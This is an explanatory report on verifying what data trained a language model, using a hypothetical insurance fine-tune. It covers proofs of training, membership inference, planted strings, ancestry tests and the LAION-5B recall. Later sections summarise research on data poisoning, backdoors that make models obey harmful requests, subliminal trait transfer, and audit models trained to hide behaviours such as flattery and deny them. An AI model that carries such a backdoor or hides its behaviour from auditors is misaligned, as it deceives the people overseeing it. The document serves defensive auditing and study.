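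Akgül, Borg and colleagues report much better figures in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). Their system combines the proofs of all the steps into one file of about 4 to 6 MB, which a recipient can check in less than 0.2 seconds. Proving a step with 2,048 tokens took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, which comes to about two to four days for 10,000 steps. The whole-number arithmetic made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity, a standard measure of uncertainty, by 2% to 3%.

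The system also proves how the trainer chose records during training. A trainer who could pick freely might commit to all one million letters and never use Marlow's. A provable sampler rules this out, and can do so without revealing which letters went into which step. This is the closest match to what the insurance company needs. But Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so nobody can tell whether the speed comes from a better method or a smaller model.

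Liang and colleagues avoid proving the training run. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These times don't depend on how long training lasted. The proof doesn't show which data produced the weights, so it supports a property claim and not a lineage claim.

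Liu and Sharma call zero-knowledge methods "usually too slow to be practical" and choose replay instead. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature.

### A design for the largest training runs

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the high overhead comes from how earlier systems work and is not a permanent barrier. They cite an earlier estimate that proving a frontier training run would add an overhead of about 500,000 times. Their design would reduce the overhead to 2% to 10% of training, mainly by proving only the steps that an auditor picks.

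The trainer first commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During the run it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between machines. Without that device, the trainer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. When the auditor picks a step, the trainer reruns it on ordinary processors and proves that randomly chosen numbers from that step are correct and match the published hashes. Checking 4,605 numbers from each large multiplication leaves about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the results.

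This proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that graphics processors use, including its rounding, so the weights in the proof are the weights of the actual run. It requires about 90 elementary equations, called constraints, for every multiplication and addition. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, proving one training step would take about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. At the speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, 1,024 graphics processors would need about seven hours for that step. The proof must therefore be limited to a sample of steps, so, as with replay, a false step could be missed.

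Little of this exists yet. The paper reports measurements of two parts of the overhead. Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors by 1.6% to 8.2%, and an early version of the hashing program added 1.6% to 3.3%. The total overhead for a 405-billion-parameter model is an estimate that assumes a faster hashing program. The figure of 90 constraints, which could be anywhere from 50 to 150, and the 36 months to a working demonstration are also estimates.

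Nobody has yet proved the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change each weight, for a complete language model in floating-point arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and accept that a fundamental obstacle to it would force them to redesign the protocol. The protocol also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, which many leading developers now use. "Possible" in the title means they know of no reason why the protocol can't work.

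### Putting questions to the committed data

The company's lawyers can't read the training data from the commitment in a proof of training. ZkAudit, a 2024 protocol by Waiwitlikhit and co-authors, addresses this with a second step that lets auditors query the committed data. An auditor can write a query as a program, such as a search for a certain policyholder's name and address. The trainer runs the program on the committed letters and returns the answer, with a proof that the program ran on exactly those letters.

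This is more useful than a proof that one exact string is absent from a hash tree, because the program can ignore extra spaces or look for similar passages. It also makes it harder to cheat by altering the text before hashing. If the trainer has to prove that the committed text produced the delivered weights, it has to train on the altered text too.

Searching everything takes a lot of computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the common SHA-256 hash at about 7,500 constraints for every 64 bytes, and assume that one processor can prove a million constraints per second. If each letter has 1,500 characters, proving that the million letters match their hashes would take about 50 hours, before any search. A hash function designed for proofs would greatly reduce that time.

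A random sample of the data is enough to answer some questions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving that a public classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, flags less than a stated share of the data. A sample could support a claim that fewer than 1% of the letters contain medical details, but it would probably miss a single policyholder's letter. Every answer reveals something about the data, and someone who could ask thousands of narrow questions might piece together a private letter. The contract should therefore state which questions the auditor may ask.

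### Where the letters and the starting weights came from

Like a matching replay, a valid proof doesn't show whether Marlow Archives copied its letters from a competitor. Akgül and colleagues include sources and licences in the commitment, so their system can prove that training took no more than a set share of its records from each source. But someone typed in those sources and licences, and the proof doesn't show whether they are correct. An auditor who replays the run might notice a competitor's letterhead, whereas nobody outside the trainer needs to see the letters to check a zero-knowledge proof.

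Signatures from the original sources would help. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study calculations that depend on answers from outside, such as human judgments or web pages. They show that zero-knowledge proofs can't cover all such calculations, but can if the outside source signs each answer. Their result is theoretical and isn't about training data, though the same idea applies. If the three insurers had signed every letter they gave to Marlow, the training proof could include a check of those signatures without revealing any of the letters. The company would still have to take the insurers' word, but no longer Marlow's. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that, for data from the web, such methods can establish which site the data came from but not whether the site was right.

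As with replay, a different dataset could in principle produce the same weights, and a strange-looking substitute is harder to detect when nobody reads the data. The trainer should therefore take the same precautions, and the proof should cover the rule that derives the order of the letters from the dataset's hash.

Software can also prove less than its users think. Xia and colleagues tested a public version of zkLLM, a system for proving that a model produced a given answer. They found that a proof still passed after somebody changed the weights, because the code never tied the weights to the claim. A buyer needs an expert to read the exact statement that the program proves and to check that proofs fail when the inputs are altered.

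The starting point is the part of that statement that matters most for completeness. If the proof shows only that training began from some committed weights, those weights could already have been trained on undisclosed letters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) avoids this by defining the task as a run from a model whose hash the customer already knows and trusts. Akgül and colleagues likewise require a public starting model. The insurance company should compute the starting commitment itself from the published base model and reject the proof if the two differ. Even then, the proof covers only the fine-tuning.

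## Testing the finished model for traces of its data

Attested hardware, replay and zero-knowledge proofs all need the trainer's cooperation. If the trainer refuses or kept no records, the insurance company can still test its copy of the model for traces of particular texts. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. It looks for overfitting, which here means a model's slightly better performance on texts it has trained on.

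Such a test can flag a letter that the trainer never used, which is a false positive, or miss one that the trainer did use. Researchers usually set the false-positive rate, the share of unused items that the test flags, at a low value such as 1%, then report the true-positive rate, the share of used items that it catches. A test that flagged letters at random would catch 1% of the used ones at a 1% false-positive rate, so a useful test has to catch many more. Some studies report only the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random used item above a random unused one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

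### Testing one letter

Suppose a policyholder suspects the trainer used one of her letters. The company runs the letter through the model, which gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a low loss means the model predicted the letter well.

A low loss may mean only that the letter is easy to predict, as a two-line request for a claim form would be. The company can correct for this with a reference model, which should resemble the tested model as closely as possible but not have trained on the letter. The published base model is the obvious choice. The company then makes the same comparison for 1,000 similar letters that the trainer can't have used. These figures are invented:

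| Text | Loss, base model | Loss, insurance model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect letter | 2.61 | 2.09 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 similar letters, on average | 2.58 | 2.08 | 0.50 |

The insurance model predicts the suspect letter much better than the base model does. It is also much better at predicting letters that weren't in its training data, because it learned from fine-tuning how insurance letters usually read. Only the extra 0.02 for the suspect letter could be a trace of that letter. To get a false-positive rate of 1%, the company sets the threshold so that ten of the 1,000 similar letters exceed it. If that threshold is 0.58, the test doesn't flag the suspect letter.

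Finding similar letters is difficult. The trainer can't have used letters that arrived after it delivered the model, but those letters may mention new products or recent storms. The model would predict them less accurately for that reason alone, which would make older letters look as if the trainer had used them.

### Why the early results misled

Much of the early research on large language models made this mistake by treating texts from before a model's training cutoff as seen and later texts as unseen. These studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but Das and co-authors showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model could beat the best reported tests on several of these benchmarks by detecting differences between the two sets of texts. When Duan and co-authors drew both sets from the same source, the tests did little better than guessing.

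These results left open whether training leaves too faint a trace or the tests were too weak to find it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known tests, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The tester trains many reference models, about half of them with the text in question and half without, and measures each model's loss on it. This gives two bell curves of losses. The score is

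Λ(x) = p_in(loss of the tested model on x) ÷ p_out(loss of the tested model on x)

where p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at that loss. A high score means that the tested model behaves more like the models that trained on x.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models for each test. When each model trained once on a standard amount of data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. For a model with 140 million parameters, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores had not been in the training data. Repeating data raised the AUC. It was 0.620 when a 44-million-parameter model trained on all the data once, and 0.744 when the model trained on half of it twice.

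Later studies reached similar conclusions. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) covered every stage of training and matched seen and unseen texts on three characteristics. Its best test reached an AUC of 0.68. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier studies overstated how well LiRA works and recommends using LiRA scores to rank items rather than to decide individual cases.

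LiRA also takes a lot of computation. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls retraining the main obstacle to routine use of tests with reference models. For the insurance model, 128 reference runs of two and a quarter hours each would take 12 days on the trainer's hardware, which a determined company could manage. But the company would also need data close to the trainer's million letters, and if it had the letters themselves, it would do better to replay the original run.

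### How faint the trace is

The most carefully controlled evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They used OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and their order. They repeated a late stage of its training, which covers 50 billion tokens, and replaced a small part of the data with 7,814 documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Each document was chosen at random from a pair of similar length and difficulty from the same kind of source. The institute's own model, which trained on the same data in the same order without these documents, served as a closer reference than any real tester would have.

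The test used 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents and added one document from each pair to the training data once. Training raised the probability of each token in the added documents by about 2% on average. The added document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so training does leave a trace. But the gain varies so much between documents that it can rarely be used to tell whether a particular document was in the training data.

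| Test | Used documents caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Best test without a reference model | 1.6% at most |
| Reference retrained on the same data in another order | 3.7% |
| Near-identical reference | 3.8% |
| The same, with each score adjusted for its noise | 8.8% |
| Near-identical reference, separate threshold for each kind of document | 16.5% |
| The same, with adjusted scores | 31.4% |

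The last two results require the tester to know what kind of document it is and to have enough unseen examples of that kind. They also combine kinds of document with very different detection rates. With separate thresholds and unadjusted scores, the test caught 52% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Insurance letters, like StackExchange posts, are short and formulaic, which may make them easier to detect. But the only reference model the company has readily available is the base model, which is a weak reference. When Banaei and colleagues used the published model from the start of the stage as the reference, the 16.5% fell to 2.8%.

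Even a 1% false-positive rate is too high for a search through many letters. Suppose the lawyers test 10,000 letters, and the trainer used 20 of them. A test that catches 3.8% of the letters used in training would find about one of the 20 and wrongly flag about 100 others.

Repeated texts are easier to find. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers once, twice, four times or eight times, the test caught 6%, 14%, 41% and 79% of them at the same false-positive rate. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one. Later training weakens the trace. By the end of the stage, documents from roughly its first sixth kept at most about a fifth of their peak measured trace. But the developer's full instruction training left 89% of the average trace, so a trainer can't rely on such training to hide earlier data.

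### Pooling many letters

Dataset inference, which Maini and co-authors introduced in 2021, tests whether a model trained on a whole collection. It combines weak signals from many items, so their random differences partly cancel out while a shared trace remains. In the OLMo experiment, the inserted document's extra gain averaged 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Averaging 13 pairs reduces the standard deviation to 0.0309 ÷ √13, or 0.0086, which makes the average gain about 2.6 times the typical random variation. At a 5% false-positive rate, 13 pairs are enough to detect the training four times out of five.

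That number applies only to the near-identical reference. The test needs 14 pairs if the reference is a model retrained in another order, and 87 if it is the published model from the start of the stage. The insurance company could probably collect a few hundred letters, so this kind of test may still be possible with a weak reference.

A poor comparison sample is a worse problem, because more letters don't correct it. Banaei and colleagues tested sets of 13 scientific papers that the model hadn't trained on, with unseen StackExchange posts as the comparison sample. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The model had trained on many other papers, which improved its predictions for papers in general.

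The safest comparison sample is one set aside at random before the trainer gets any data. One of the three insurers named in Marlow's record could take 4,000 letters, choose 2,000 at random to supply to Marlow, and keep the rest. If the model predicts the supplied letters better on average than the retained ones, by more than chance would explain, the trainer very probably used at least some of the supplied letters. The insurer has to keep the retained letters private, because a trainer that obtained them could train on them too and remove the difference.

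### Planting a random string

A membership test that relies on similar letters has only an estimated false-positive rate, and the estimate depends on how similar the letters are. A data owner who plants a random string in its own data can calculate the exact false-positive rate of a test for that string.

Suppose an insurer generates 1,000 random reference numbers of equal length, picks one at random, and puts it in the letters it releases. Later it measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model wasn't trained on those letters, the planted number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. This holds for any model, and the insurer doesn't need a sample of letters that the model was never trained on. If the insurer also plants a number from a second list of 1,000, the chance that both planted numbers have the lowest loss in their lists without training on the letters is 1 in a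 million.

To convince anyone else, the insurer should publish a hash of both the list and the planted number before it releases the letters. It must also count every test, because if it tests 20 models that weren't trained on the letters, there is a 2% chance that at least one ranks the planted number first. A poor ranking doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the letters. The trainer's filters may have removed odd-looking numbers, or the planted number may have appeared too few times in the training data to affect the ranking.

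Planted strings could also expose a false origin record. If Marlow copied its letters from a competitor that had planted such a number in them, the competitor could find the number in the finished model, even though the trainer had acted in good faith. The result would show that the competitor's text reached the model, but not who supplied it. The method doesn't work for letters that were sent out without a planted string.

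### Finding a model's parent

The trainer's record also lists a base model, and two further tests can check whether the finished model descends from it. Both use random choices that developers already make during training.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model descends from another, using the order of the suspected parent's training data. Developers normally shuffle training data, and models tend to predict text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The tester takes a sample of the parent's data, records each item's position, and measures how well the model being tested predicts each item. If the predictions improve with later positions, that model probably descends from the parent, since an unrelated model has no connection to the shuffle. The p-value is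 the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the models are unrelated, and it is exact if the shuffle was random.

The tester therefore needs the suspected parent's training data, in order, and the other model's token probabilities. The correlations are tiny, mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be detected with many examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo families. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict text.

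This test's power probably depends on how the developer adjusts the step size during training. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the step size shrank to zero by the end, and a document's position in the training order made little difference to its final trace. Traces of late documents had less time to fade but were weaker to begin with.

The same method revealed an apparently false statement about training data, though there is no sign that anyone meant to deceive. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training, was trained on a version of the Pile dataset with duplicates removed. However, its predictions correlate with the training order of the original version, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

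*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights to check whether one descends from the other. The tester needs both models' weights but no training data, so the insurance company can run the test itself on the delivered model and the published base model. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units that start with random weights. Their numbering is arbitrary, and ordinary training doesn't change it. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, most units pair with the unit of the same number. If the models started separately, the pairing looks random, which again allows an exact p-value.

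Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after it was derived from its parent. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

A trainer can defeat the simple version by renumbering the units, which doesn't affect the model's output. A second version still works after renumbering and can compare models of different designs, but it has no proven error rate. Its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were close to those of an exact test.

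Neither version shows which data a model was trained on. Two models trained on identical data count as independent if they started from different random weights. A match with the declared base model would support that entry in the trainer's record, but the trainer could still have trained the base further on undisclosed letters. A match with some other model would contradict the record, unless that model comes from the same base.

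### When the recipient has no files

The insurance company has the weights, so access doesn't limit which tests it can run. If the trainer offered the model only as an online service, the company couldn't compare weights, but it could still run the other tests if the service returned token probabilities for text the company supplied. Testing is harder but not impossible if the service returns only predicted tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated the probabilities from such predictions and still obtained low p-values in their ancestry test.

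If the tester has only text that the model wrote, ancestry is much harder to establish. One method counts short phrases that the text shares with different parts of the parent's training data. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, 640,000 tokens of output gave a median p-value of 0.3, which is no evidence of ancestry, and 6.4 million tokens gave 0.002. A second method retrains the parent's last stage on reshuffled data and checks whether the original parent predicts the text better than the retrained versions do. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the median p-value was about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more.

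A tester who sees only the model's text output could also give it the start of a letter and see whether it completes the rest. An exact copy of a long, unusual passage would be strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but failure to produce one is only weak evidence that it wasn't. Hayes and colleagues estimated that, of the training texts LiRA identified most confidently, even the easiest to extract would take more than 230,000 attempts.

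### What a result can settle

A positive result can contradict an attestation. If an insurer's planted number ranks first among 1,000, and the trainer's signed list contains none of that insurer's letters, the trainer has to explain how the number got into the model. The same result could contradict a public training-data summary. The company should also test the base model, because the letters may have been in its training data. In that case, the trainer's statement about its own fine-tuning run could still be true.

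A negative result can't show that data was absent. Suppose the lawyers think there is a 10% chance that the trainer used a certain letter, and they have a test that catches 3.8% of used letters at a 1% false-positive rate. A negative result lowers the chance only to 9.7%, because the test misses most used letters. A positive result raises it to about 30%, which is enough reason to ask the trainer for records but not to accuse the trainer of using the letter.

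Pooling makes a negative result more informative, but only about the collection that the company tests, and proving completeness would mean ruling out every undeclared text. Finding traces of the declared letters doesn't prove completeness either, because a model can show every sign of having trained on the declared data and still have trained on more, as Liu and Sharma point out about the overfitting test of Choi and colleagues.

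For declared data, however, a negative result can be evidence against the trainer's claim. If the trainer says it used all 200,000 of Marlow's letters, a well-matched test on several thousand of them should find a trace. If the test finds none, the company has good reason to ask whether the trainer used those letters at all.

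## What a true record says about safety

Suppose the trainer's lineage attestation is completely true. The million letters came from the stated sources, the trainer used all of them and nothing else, and the base model's publisher has supplied an equally good record. The insurance company then knows what went into the model, but it still doesn't know how the model will treat policyholders, which is what it wants to find out.

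A complete record supports some conclusions about safety, mostly about what the model can't do. The model can't have memorised a letter it was never trained on. If every letter came directly from an insurer's own files, a stranger can't have influenced the fine-tuning by posting text on the web. It is much harder to tell from a list of letters what the model learned from them.

### A few hundred documents in a million

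Poisoning means planting material in training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents such an attack takes.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was mild, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

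The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. These results suggest that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

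Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, this time with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

In the insurance dataset, 250 letters would be 0.025% of the records. The 250 figure comes from training from scratch, and the fine-tuning tests used far fewer than a million records, so 250 isn't a threshold for this model. But the company shouldn't assume that a million harmless letters would cancel the effect of a few hundred bad ones.

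The trainer would hash and sign those 250 letters like the rest. It could prove that each one is in the dataset, and a replay or a hardware report would confirm that it trained the model on them. The spot check of 300 random letters would have only a 7% chance of including one. Someone would have to read about 12,000 random letters to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and would still have to recognise it as bad.

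A backdoor can also come from the base model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor can survive such training on clean data, and that capability tests on ordinary inputs didn't reveal it. Fine-tuning on a million harmless letters might therefore leave an inherited backdoor in place.

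### Data that carries a hidden trait

A reader who happened on a poisoned letter might at least notice something odd in it. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and co-authors first reported in 2025, leaves much less to notice. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) outlines the experiment, which in a typical version goes like this:

1. The researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls.
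2. They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers, and filter out any answer that refers to the trait.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the numbers alone.
4. They ask the student about animals, and it names owls.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a wider family of such effects, in which human readers and language model judges detect little or no trace of the trait in the training data.

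Cloud and co-authors found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they started from different random weights. Their explanation is that learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. If both started from the same weights, this also makes the student's answers more like the teacher's on other subjects, such as owls.

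More recent work has loosened this condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They compared these students with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The gain is the percentage-point rise in the probability that the student names the animal.

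| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect is much stronger here when the teacher and student share a base model, but it doesn't require one. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, sharing a base did not consistently strengthen it. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary filtered text, which resembles insurance letters more than number sequences do.

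Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the Pythia students still picked up 40% to 92% of the preference, and the OLMo students picked up 5% to 36%.

The traits in these tests were preferences for animals, trees and colours, and most of the models were small. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that it got worse at predicting text. These results are too limited to show that a harmful trait would pass as easily through business letters.

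Even so, the lineage should include the model that writes synthetic data. Suppose one supplier had a language model write 50,000 of its letters. Listing their source as "synthetic" isn't enough, because two models could write equally sensible letters and pass on different traits. The record should give the exact version of the model that wrote them, its base model, any fine-tuning and the instructions it received, since an instruction alone can create the bias. If the insurance model has the same base, the company has more reason to test it for the letter-writing model's traits.

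The EU's summary form asks which models produced synthetic data, but a product name doesn't identify the version or the instructions the model was given. The generating model's own training data also matters. Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with equally strong preferences could pass on quite different amounts of the preference, depending on how their training documents had expressed it. If the generating model is a commercial one available only online, the company using its output probably can't get a record of its training data and should mark it as unknown.

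### Working through a recall

Meiklejohn and colleagues list training on restricted or poisoned data among the risks in the supply chain for open models. A trainer usually doesn't know that some of its data is bad when it signs an attestation, so the attestation is most useful later, when someone discovers the problem.

Suppose that Marlow Archives withdraws its 200,000 letters because an intruder had planted documents among them. The trainer has made 12 models since it bought the letters. With signed records for all of them, the recall could go as follows:

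1. The trainer looks up the root hash of Marlow's letters, and the root of every later dataset whose record names that one as a parent.
2. It searches the training records for any of these roots and finds four models.
3. It searches for models that started from one of those four, or that trained on text that one of them wrote, and finds three more.
4. It compares the hashes of all seven with the files that its customers are running, and tells those customers.

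The trainer can then withdraw, test or retrain seven models instead of 12. Without the records, it would have to treat all 12 as suspect or rely on people's memories. The benefit is substantial even if nobody spotted the problem beforehand. But the other five models are clear only if their records are complete, and the third step works only if the trainer recorded which models generated its synthetic data.

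### What LAION could trace

The withdrawal of LAION-5B shows how a recall goes without such records. The non-profit LAION had published the dataset, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that some of the links led to known images of child sexual abuse, and that developers had used the dataset to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December (LAION, 2023).

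LAION could trace the bad entries fairly well because it had computed hashes of the images in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could swap them. Child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers supplied hashes of known abuse images. LAION (2024) compared the two sets and found 2,236 links to remove, without opening any of them. Many of those links were probably already dead. LAION released the cleaned list as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024.

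LAION could also help people who had built other datasets from the list. They can compare the old list with the new one and delete every entry that has disappeared. Because LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, the comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal.

Finding the copies was much harder. LAION took down those it knew about and publicly urged everyone else to delete or clean theirs. The Stanford Internet Observatory points out that it is difficult to clean an open dataset or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the data. Because web links change and die, even a developer that admitted using LAION-5B might not know which of the 2,236 images it had downloaded unless it had kept the files or their hashes.

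Neither of LAION's announcements included a recall of the models trained on the data. When the cleaned version came out, David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, was still on Hugging Face eight months after the report. The company Runway removed it that week, a few days after a researcher at Berkeley asked why it was still there. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

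The Stanford report had already named the model in that case, so the obstacle wasn't lineage but the lack of anyone with both the duty and the power to withdraw it. Records would have helped more with finding the tools built on the model, since Stable Diffusion is, according to Tech Policy Press, a component of thousands of image-generating tools. Even with a perfect list of those tools, copies would have remained on people's own computers.

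### What GUAC does today

The developers of GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition) hope it will one day run such searches automatically. Google, Purdue University and the company Kusari started the project. Patel, Lum and Torres-Arias (2025) explain in *GUAC 1.0 is Now Available* that GUAC collects bills of materials and turns them into a graph, a network of entries and the links between them. It then adds information from other services, such as known security holes and licences. If somebody finds a hole in a software package, GUAC can show an organisation what it could patch, starting with the package itself.

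The announcement of version 1.0 covers software packages, program files and container images, but doesn't mention models or datasets. In the OpenSSF podcast a year later, listing every model trained on a bad dataset was still a goal. The records are a bigger obstacle than the search software, since Tan and colleagues observe that producers rarely bind claims about a model's data lineage to the model cryptographically.

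The insurance company could use GUAC today to find which of its container images include a faulty version of a machine-learning library. To find models affected by a withdrawn dataset, it would probably have to keep its own index. For a dozen models, a table listing each model's hash with the hashes of its datasets would be enough.

### Screening the data

A record needs other controls alongside it, including data screening, which the trainer should do before signing anything. The evidence for screening is strongest for material already known to be bad. LAION filtered its dataset for illegal images before release, but a later comparison of hashes found links that the filters had missed. LAION and the Stanford Internet Observatory both recommend checking new data against lists of known hashes, though this can't detect material that nobody has reported yet.

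Results vary widely for new poisoned data. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for data that combines images and text. In its developers' tests on 19 poisoned collections, the filter caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. If it worked equally well on the insurance letters, it would remove 246 of the 250 poisoned letters, along with about 54,000 harmless ones. The trainer could do without the harmless letters, and the four remaining poisoned letters may well be too few to create a backdoor.

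But the letters are text, and a test on text had much worse results. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tried several filters, including a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples, which looked like normal training data on the right subject. An attestation's statement that the trainer "screened" the data is therefore worth little unless it names the filter and reports how well that filter works on similar data.

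Reading the text is even less useful against subliminal learning. Hadley and Gultepe write in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that standard audits of the input data would miss the signal. They report a more promising approach, examining how each example would change a model's weights. In their experiments, those changes correlated with the bias they had added to the teacher's internal calculations. The result is early, and the method is not yet a ready-made screening tool.

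### Testing the behaviour

The company should also test the finished model, whatever its record contains. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence on how much such tests find. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

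The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated a wide range of text for the model to continue. With that tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The behaviour was much harder to find in models trained on examples of it. Testing is worth doing, but a model that passes could still have a hidden behaviour.

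A backdoor is even harder to find, because the tester has to include the trigger in a prompt and probably doesn't know what it is. The lineage record can improve the tests. If the company has doubts about Marlow, it can ask for a second model trained on the other 800,000 letters, which would take less than two hours to train, and ask both models the same questions. The questions should include passages from Marlow's own letters, since a planted trigger would probably appear somewhere in those letters.
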